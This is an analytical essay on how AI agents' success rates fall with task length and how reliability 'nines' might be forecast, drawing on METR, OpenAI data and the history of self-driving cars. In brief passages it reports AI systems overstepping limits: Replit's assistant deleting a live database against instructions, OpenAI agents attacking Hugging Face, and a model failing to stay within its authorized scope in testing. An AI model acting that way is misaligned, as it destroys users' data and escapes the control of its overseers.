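Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This would happen if a long task were a chain of short steps, each with the same chance of ending the attempt. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

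S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. Since S(h) is one half, the half-life is also the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time.

The longest task that an agent completes with probability p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. At 80% reliability this is 0.32h, and at 99% it is only 0.0145h. On very short tasks the chance of failure is almost proportional to length, so each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the longest feasible task about tenfold.

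The model also predicts how long it will take for the success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 50% to a higher level as new agents are released. If half-lives double every four months, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. The table uses Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as the half-life and compares Ord's original assumption of seven-month doubling with the faster recent pace.

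| Success rate | Longest task as a share of the half-life | Longest task if the half-life is 4 hours 49 minutes | Delay with 7-month doubling | Delay with 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 seconds | 66 months | 38 months |

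Opus 4.5 doesn't fit a constant half-life. It completed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes about 50% of the time, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a half-life of 84 minutes, and an agent with that half-life would complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes only about 9% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25, close enough to the expected 0.32 that the difference could be measurement error.

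### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant risk with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how the risk of death or breakdown changes over time. The formula becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), which is the same as Ord's model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model he tested (between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent ones) and about 0.37 for people.

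This persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant half-life (Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). If the risk of failure falls during a task, agents do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. But a k of 0.6, which Ord took as typical of the models, would still give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's figure of 27. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other models, and suspected noise in the data.

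Hamilton interprets the falling risk as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do this better. But as Ord had pointed out in his 2025 paper, the same pattern could arise without any recovery from mistakes if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, even though the risk on each task stays constant. The overall risk falls because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures, leaving mainly easy ones among the successes. GPT-5 completed many tasks either every time or never, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a great deal.

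Human success rates also fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant risk would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the correct figure is about 0.4% and the gap is much larger than he stated.

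The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues from the human results that if people also fail more often on long tasks, requiring the same success rate at every length may understate how quickly AI is approaching human ability. This is a reasonable objection to defining human-level work by a fixed 80% or 99% success rate, but it matters less to someone who needs a result that is almost always right. METR also observed that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so their true success rates are probably higher than measured.

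### Four minutes or seven seconds

METR takes a model's 50% and 80% time horizons from the same logistic curve, so those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. For Opus 4.5, the curve's slope (β) is about 0.58. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. Assuming a constant risk of failure instead gives about 4 minutes.

| Curve for Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
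|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, with METR's 50% horizon as the half-life | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| A Weibull curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons | 27 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |

The constant-risk figure is easy to reject because it already gets the 80% horizon wrong. Choosing between the other two curves is much harder. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, because the two are nearly identical in the middle, where most of the data are. They diverge at the ends. Ord reports that in Hamilton's full analysis the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one, and he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

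The time needed to add a nine of reliability is equally uncertain. On Opus 4.5's logistic curve, each further nine shortens the tasks the model can do by a factor of about 50, rather than 10. If future models had curves of the same shape and their horizons doubled every four months, each nine would take about 23 months instead of 13.

Extrapolation also gives strange results for Mythos Preview, which has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. If it is 32 hours, the curve is shallower and the 99% horizon falls to about 50 seconds. This drop is an artifact of the extrapolation, because a better result on long tasks is not evidence that the model is worse on short ones.

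The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about an eighth of a second at 99.9% reliability. The shortest tasks in METR's original suite take a person about one second, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so no task in the suite is short enough to test that figure.

Measuring high reliability directly would take far more tasks. By the rule of three used for test miles, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of similar length without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Fithian's whole data set had 228 tasks, ranging from seconds to many hours long. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the logistic curve from the Weibull curve would take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR adds that a few broken tasks could ruin such a measurement. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of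 a fault in the test, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

The trends in METR's 50% and 80% time horizons are similar, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. That is a sensible guess about the pace, but forecasting also requires a starting point, and the possible starting points for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of about 100.

### The same success rate, different reliability

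A success rate also leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on standards from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to define twelve measurements. These cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes and can tell when it is likely to fail, as well as how much damage its failures do.

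One way to measure consistency is to run each task several times, calculate the success rate p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². Consider two agents that each succeed half the time overall. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1, the maximum. The other has an even chance of completing each task, so it scores 0. The first is much easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, much as a driverless taxi company limits where and in what conditions its cars drive.

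The robustness tests introduce faults such as a tool that stops responding, rearrange the format of data, or reword the instructions. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", it scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording. The self-knowledge test compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Results were similar for all the major companies' models. This finding and METR's finding that the 80% horizon keeps doubling could both be true, though they seem to conflict. As models improve, tasks move from "always fails" through "sometimes succeeds" to "always succeeds". If new tasks enter the middle group as fast as others leave it, the model can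 do more work without becoming more consistent. Under Rabanser and colleagues' scoring, a model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so some inconsistency is a normal stage of progress.

The study's overall score is a limited measure of nines of reliability. It is an average between 0 and 1, so a tenfold cut in a small failure rate, from 1% to 0.1%, hardly changes it. The score also drops when an agent reaches the right answer by different routes, which matters to an auditor but often not to the person who wanted the answer. All 15 models date from before the second half of 2026, so the study doesn't cover the newest ones.

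They leave severity out of the average because averaging could hide a few catastrophic failures among many harmless ones. One of their examples is the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. METR's tasks rarely test for such failures. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, partly because METR itself says that very few penalize a mistake. An agent gets full marks if it corrects its error, but after deleting a customer's data it may be unable to recover them.

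### How often agents need help at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose result was uncertain.

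An intervention is similar to a disengagement in a test car, and the intervention rate has similar weaknesses. For example, it counts an intervention whether a researcher adds a forgotten detail or rescues a failing project.

In November, OpenAI published the success rates of agents working without help. Its follow-up report, *Research acceleration*, gives figures for two groups of tasks in March and October. The last two columns below are rough calculations from those figures, using a logistic curve like METR's and assuming that typical tasks in the two groups took 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

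| Month in 2026 | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. The 80% figures could easily be wrong, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of several minutes. But the technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar result in September from OpenAI's earlier charts, estimating that the 80% horizon had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July.

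Naam has since added data from Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Using a rule of thumb that links a general index of AI ability to METR's horizons, he calculates that benchmarks would have predicted horizons 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the models are different.

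Much of that gap may come from how the two organizations measure human time. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists as three hours long could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes.

A constant tenfold gap can't explain the difference in growth, because it would leave the doubling time unchanged. On METR's tasks the 50% and 80% horizons grew together, whereas at OpenAI the 80% horizon seems to have lagged far behind. One possible reason is the variety of the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when starting one, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. If agents always failed at a quarter of their work, their success rate could never reach 80%, however short the tasks became, but progress on the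 other three quarters could still raise the 50% horizon quickly.

Automatic checks may also miss mistakes in real work. OpenAI found that assignments that seemed finished could contain errors that needed substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

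METR generally compares models on a fixed set of tasks, but OpenAI's researchers gave agents increasingly long and demanding ones during 2026. An October task may therefore have been harder than a March task of the same length. If so, the nearly flat 80% horizon understates the agents' improvement. Waymo's disengagement figures similarly got worse when it moved more of its testing to San Francisco.

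## Should the driving record make us expect AI milestones later?

The driving record is a good reason to expect a long wait for AI that works unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences. It is a much weaker reason to expect a long wait before AI first performs a task, or before people find it useful under supervision. Many arguments about whether AI is "like self-driving" go wrong because the two sides mean different milestones.

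### Karpathy's decade, and his change of mind

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy told Patel that people should talk about a "decade of agents" instead of a year of agents. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. He said nobody would yet give an agent an employee's work because agents couldn't use a computer well enough or remember what people told them.

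Drawing on his years at Tesla, he argued that a demonstration is far from a product wherever failure does too much harm. Closing that gap, he said, takes a "march of nines", in which reliability rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%, and so on. He said the same applies to serious software, since one mistake could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

The ten-year figure doesn't follow from the march of nines, however. Deriving it would require knowing how many nines agents have, how many they need and how long each takes, and Karpathy gave none of these. When Patel asked why he expected a decade and not one year or fifty, he cited about 15 years of watching other people's predictions and said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

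Within three months he had changed part of his view. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as saying that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". One agent built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, work that would have taken a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

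Karpathy had clearly abandoned the claim that agents "just don't work", at least for programming. But he gave no new date for the employee-like agent in those statements, and in February he still wrote that agents need human direction, judgement and oversight. An agent can be very useful to a programmer who watches it and still be years from replacing that programmer. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to 凤凰网, so he now has a stake in the industry's success, though he changed his mind before joining.

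Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he wrote about the interview. He then saw that Karpathy was using the word "agent" differently, and noticed how much depended on the definition (Willison, 2025).

Other people's forecasts also moved quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was shifting again. If a few months of new products can change a forecast that much, the forecaster probably had little evidence about the long run.

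### Marcus on unusual cases

Marcus's argument doesn't depend on the pace of improvement. He says neural networks are bad at outliers, meaning cases far from their training examples. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* uses a crash involving an overturned double trailer as its main example. Koopman explained that a neural network may not recognize the trailer if it never trained on pictures of one, whereas a person would see that something big was in the road.

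Marcus wants systems to learn an abstract rule, such as "don't run into big things", that holds whichever way a trailer is lying. Calculators apply abstract rules to numbers they have never processed before. In his 1990s experiments, small neural networks generalized a little but failed badly on anything far from their training data, and he believes that today's much larger ones have the same flaw. He concludes that nobody should think AGI is close until someone finds a general solution to this problem. In an earlier post, *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he added that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers. If so, general-purpose AI faces a longer tail of edge cases than driving does.

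The results from simulated road works in *Dash2Sim* fit his argument, since planners with hand-written rules beat those that relied entirely on learning. Waymo's school-bus failures fit it less well. They came from a conflict between two sensible rules, and another abstract rule would have helped only if it established which of the two took priority.

The sudden improvement in coding agents is also a problem for his argument. He says the outlier problem has been constant for 30 years, so it can't explain why agents failed in one season and worked in the next. It might still explain the failures that remain. His narrower 2026 complaint, about the lack of data at 95% or 99% reliability, could be right even if outliers are becoming less of a problem.

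### Cummings on what driving shows

Cummings wrote her essay for IEEE Spectrum in 2023, more than two years before the agents that changed Karpathy's mind. She argued that driving systems use the same statistical principles as language models, but guess the next steering input instead of the next word.

Several of Cummings's lessons bear on forecasts. Automation shifts human error from driving to programming, where it stays hidden until something triggers it. Failures are hard to predict. In "phantom braking", for example, a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and the cause was still unknown when Cummings wrote. Even stopping safely can cause trouble when many systems do it at once. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre.

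She also wrote that language models can't learn about something new until it appears often enough in their training data, but this lesson has aged less well. An agent can now read about a new law on the day it passes, if someone supplies the text or the agent finds it. Karpathy compares text in a model's context to working memory, and what it learned in training to a hazy recollection.

Cummings was arguing for regulation and gave no dates for AI. She also noted an important difference between the two technologies: a language model may produce nonsense, while a car can kill. That difference shrinks as companies let AI agents delete files and spend money.

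### What is easier than driving?

A car gets one attempt at each junction, while a programming agent can run its tests, discard a bad result and try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, and the tests catch every mistake, seven attempts give a success rate above 99% and ten give about 99.9%. Adding another nine to that rate takes three or four more attempts, which is far less work than years of engineering.

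In practice attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks showed. Tests also miss mistakes. Suppose they accept every correct result and one wrong result in 20. If the agent is right half the time and keeps trying until the tests pass, about 5% of the results it delivers are wrong, however many attempts it makes. For 99.9% of delivered results to be right, the tests could accept only about one wrong result in a thousand. Engineers still have to add each nine of reliability, now by improving the tests, and they can't write a test for a rare case that nobody has thought of. Similarly, people can undo a mistake only after they notice it.

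A person can also review an agent's output before it is used. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to write something and two to review an agent's draft. If 80% of the drafts are good and the programmer rewrites the rest from scratch, the average job takes 3.6 hours. Raising the share of good drafts to 99% cuts the average only to 2.1 hours, so most of the benefit comes with a success rate that would be far too low for a driverless car. But if the review took seven hours, the average job with the 80% agent would take 8.6 hours, longer than doing it by hand.

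Reviewers are also falling behind. In October 2026 Karpathy said that AI could finish in weeks some projects that would once have taken top professionals years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He warned that people struggle to understand the output when thousands of agents work together. His examples were the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had just released and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People were still working out what had happened in that incident months later. Reviewers can also stop paying attention, as Uber's safety driver did while watching television.

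Software also spreads faster than cars. Patel noted that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, 凤凰网 reports, while Waymo has reached about a dozen cities in six years. But using a chatbot is very different from letting it run a department. Karpathy expects AI at work to raise its own legal and insurance questions, and to meet people who obstruct it, as some have obstructed Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Each employer has its own records, permissions and unwritten rules, so AI may have to adapt to each company,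 somewhat as a driverless car has to adapt to each new city.

Patel thought even that comparison favoured AI. He argued to Karpathy that self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which general models now bring to any new job, so entering a new field would be hard but would not take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure "how much we're getting for free". He said agents do poorly on things unlike anything on the internet, which is close to Marcus's complaint. But he granted that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one way, since its abilities don't come as a by-product of something more general.

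Finally, AI can help repair AI. The writer Tom Reed doubts that this can go far inside a laboratory. In a passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, he argues that an isolated system improving itself against benchmarks would get better at the benchmarks but fail to generalize "beyond the lab". He thinks most problems appear only through slow, expensive contact with the real world.

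Reed may be right, because the fix can be a small part of the drive-fail-fix cycle. If a company waits nine months for a rare failure and spends three months fixing it, an AI that fixes it instantly shortens the cycle by only a quarter. But an agent with many users encounters rare cases quickly, and engineers can often copy a software system exactly for testing, which they can't do with a street. Reed's objection is therefore much stronger for a drug trial than for a database.

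### When the last few percent hold most of the value

*Value of the Long Tail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a self-driving car that needs a person to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. It guesses that this car would have less than 10% of the value of a fully driverless one, and perhaps less than 1%, because someone would still have to sit in the driver's seat.

The author had seen the same problem at a mortgage start-up. The company wanted to automate loan approvals and judged, correctly, that about 90% of the approval conditions were manageable. But most loans had something odd about them, such as income from alimony, an unfinished roof repair or a former spouse on the title, so most applications still needed a person even though each oddity was uncommon. If a loan has 20 conditions and a computer has a 90% chance of handling each one, independently of the rest, it can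 complete only 12% of loans alone.

The essay gives two reasons why partial automation was worth so little. First, handing over to a person takes too long. A person can't take the wheel in half a second, and a customer who wants an instant answer won't wait for a clerk. Second, mortgage requirements depend on one another, so a clerk must understand the whole application to handle one odd condition, and understanding it is most of the work.

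*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar result in economic theory. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks may add little or no output, because the worker keeps doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more.

Waymo found a way around the first reason. Its cars can usually stop and wait for remote assistance, so one person can serve dozens of them. Such a car still needs people, but it's worth far more than 1% of a fully driverless one. The value of automation therefore depends on its failure rate, on whether the system can recognize trouble and wait safely, and on how much the person helping has to learn first.

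### Three kinds of work

The essay's reasons, together with the cost of a failure, help to sort tasks by how closely they resemble driving.

| | Drafting code under review | Running a company's payments unattended | AI research for weeks without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | A reviewer's time, or far more if the mistake reaches users | Money that may never come back | Wasted weeks, a false result, or actions nobody authorized |
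| Ease of checking | Tests and a reader catch many mistakes | Totals are easy to check, but a fake invoice can look genuine | Easy for a faster program, hard for an explanation |
| Time to react | Hours or days | Very little, unless the company delays payments | Plenty, if anyone is watching |
| Resemblance to driving | Weak | Strong | Strong for trust, weak for a first success |

Drafting code is the best case for the optimists because an agent can fail often and still save time. Karpathy's own habits changed within months. But his warning about leaked data still applies to any draft that a reviewer approves without understanding it. As agents write more code, reviewers will be tempted to skim it, and the work will move towards the second column without anyone deciding it should.

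Making payments is much more like driving. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month, an agent that gets 99.9% of them right makes ten mistakes, and one that gets 99.99% right makes one. Retrying can make things worse, because the agent may pay the same bill twice.

Payment systems also face deliberate exploitation, which is rare on roads. Once fraudsters find a case the system handles badly, they use it repeatedly, so a rare case becomes common. A reader of the LessWrong essay commented that people will accept an automated system's mistakes if they are far fewer than a person's and of the same kind. An agent that paid an invoice any clerk would have rejected would fail that test even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

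A company could restrict the agent's operating domain, as Waymo did with its cars. It might let the agent make only small payments to known suppliers, and hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it. These limits could make an imperfect agent useful years before anyone trusts it with the whole account.

Unsupervised research is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each working day of making an unnoticed mistake that spoils everything after it. About 18% of four-week projects would go wrong, and nobody would know which ones. Someone who checked the work weekly would catch many of these mistakes within days, but the research would then be supervised.

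A lot depends on how easily the project's results can be checked. In a 2026 talk summarized in jc-aiwiki's *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy said that the latest language models "automate what you can verify". If an agent claims to have made a program run twice as fast, a colleague can time the program. If it claims to have explained why a model behaves safely, checking the explanation may take as long as the research did. A company can run 100 agents on the first kind of project and keep the one that succeeds, but on the second kind it may be unable to tell which agent succeeded.

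### Done once, useful under supervision, or trusted alone

Ten years passed between Google's 100-mile routes and the first driverless service open to the public, and no driverless car can go everywhere yet. Someone in 2010 who used the long tail to argue against driverless cars everywhere by 2020 would have been right, although the same argument would have failed if used to deny that a computer could already drive 100 miles.

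Recent evidence about AI is similarly mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who used the driving record to predict slow progress on benchmarks would probably have underestimated it even more. A long tail of rare failures delays progress on most benchmarks very little, because they measure whether a system can do something.

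In September 2026, on the other hand, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI missed a date because of reliability, much as driverless-car companies had. But the report gives no failure rate, so we can't tell whether the model was one nine of reliability short of OpenAI's standard or four. This is also only one release, and OpenAI may fix the problem quickly.

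*Self-driving car bets* draws on its author's experience of betting on when driverless cars would arrive. The experience "tempered" the author's expectations for AI, but not below a 30% chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years. The estimate stayed that high mainly because people who worked on self-driving had thought a 30% chance of success by July 2023 was too high, whereas the AGI researchers the author most respected thought 30% by July 2033 was too low.

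This is a reasonable way to use one disappointing case, but the experts have to be chosen carefully. A forecaster who had listened only to driverless-car executives' public promises would have had no warning of the delays. The bettor chose researchers for their track records, which is better than choosing them for their fame, but researchers with a good record on benchmarks may not be good at judging when systems will be safe to run unsupervised.

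### A date for each level of reliability

A forecaster can give a separate date for each success rate instead of a single date when AI will "do" a job. Suppose agents complete half of some kind of task at the end of 2026. The table shows how many years they would need to reach higher rates. The first two columns of years assume time horizons keep doubling every four months, and the last uses the average fall in Cruise's disengagement rate from 2017 to 2022.

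| Success rate | Constant risk of failure during a task | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Cruise's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 2.0 years | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 99.9% | 3.1 years | 5.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 99.99% | 4.3 years | 7.6 years | 9.6 years |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade is close to the bottom right-hand figure, so it's plausible for work that needs 99.99% reliability and improves as slowly as driving did. The same assumptions give less than two years for work that is useful at 90% reliability. All of these figures assume steady improvement and no group of tasks at which agents always fail.

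The forecaster has to decide which row matters, based on how much harm a failure would do, how many tasks there are and how well the work is checked. For code under careful review, even a 50% success rate may be enough, and the date for that row has already passed.

For the payments, suppose agents get 99% right at the end of 2026 and the company can tolerate one mistake a month. The agents then need two more nines of reliability, which they would reach between early 2029 and early 2032. If a one-day hold lets staff catch nine in ten mistakes, the agents need only one more nine, and the range becomes early 2028 to mid-2029. Getting legal approval and earning customers' trust could add delay, which the forecaster should estimate separately because better software won't necessarily shorten it.

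Agents may not yet succeed half the time on research projects that would take a person two weeks. If the trends continue, they would reach that rate in early 2027 on METR's tasks and at about the end of 2028 on OpenAI's internal ones. They would reach a 99% success rate between early 2029 and the spring of 2033. This range is wide because it combines two uncertain trends, but it's more useful than a single date for "automated AI research", which could mean either 50% or 99% success.

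Separate dates also make it easier to decide which ones should change in response to news. A benchmark record is a reason to bring forward the date of the first success, but by itself it is little evidence about the later rows. If a model oversteps its permissions in testing, the dates for working alone should move back, but the date for supervised use may not need to change.
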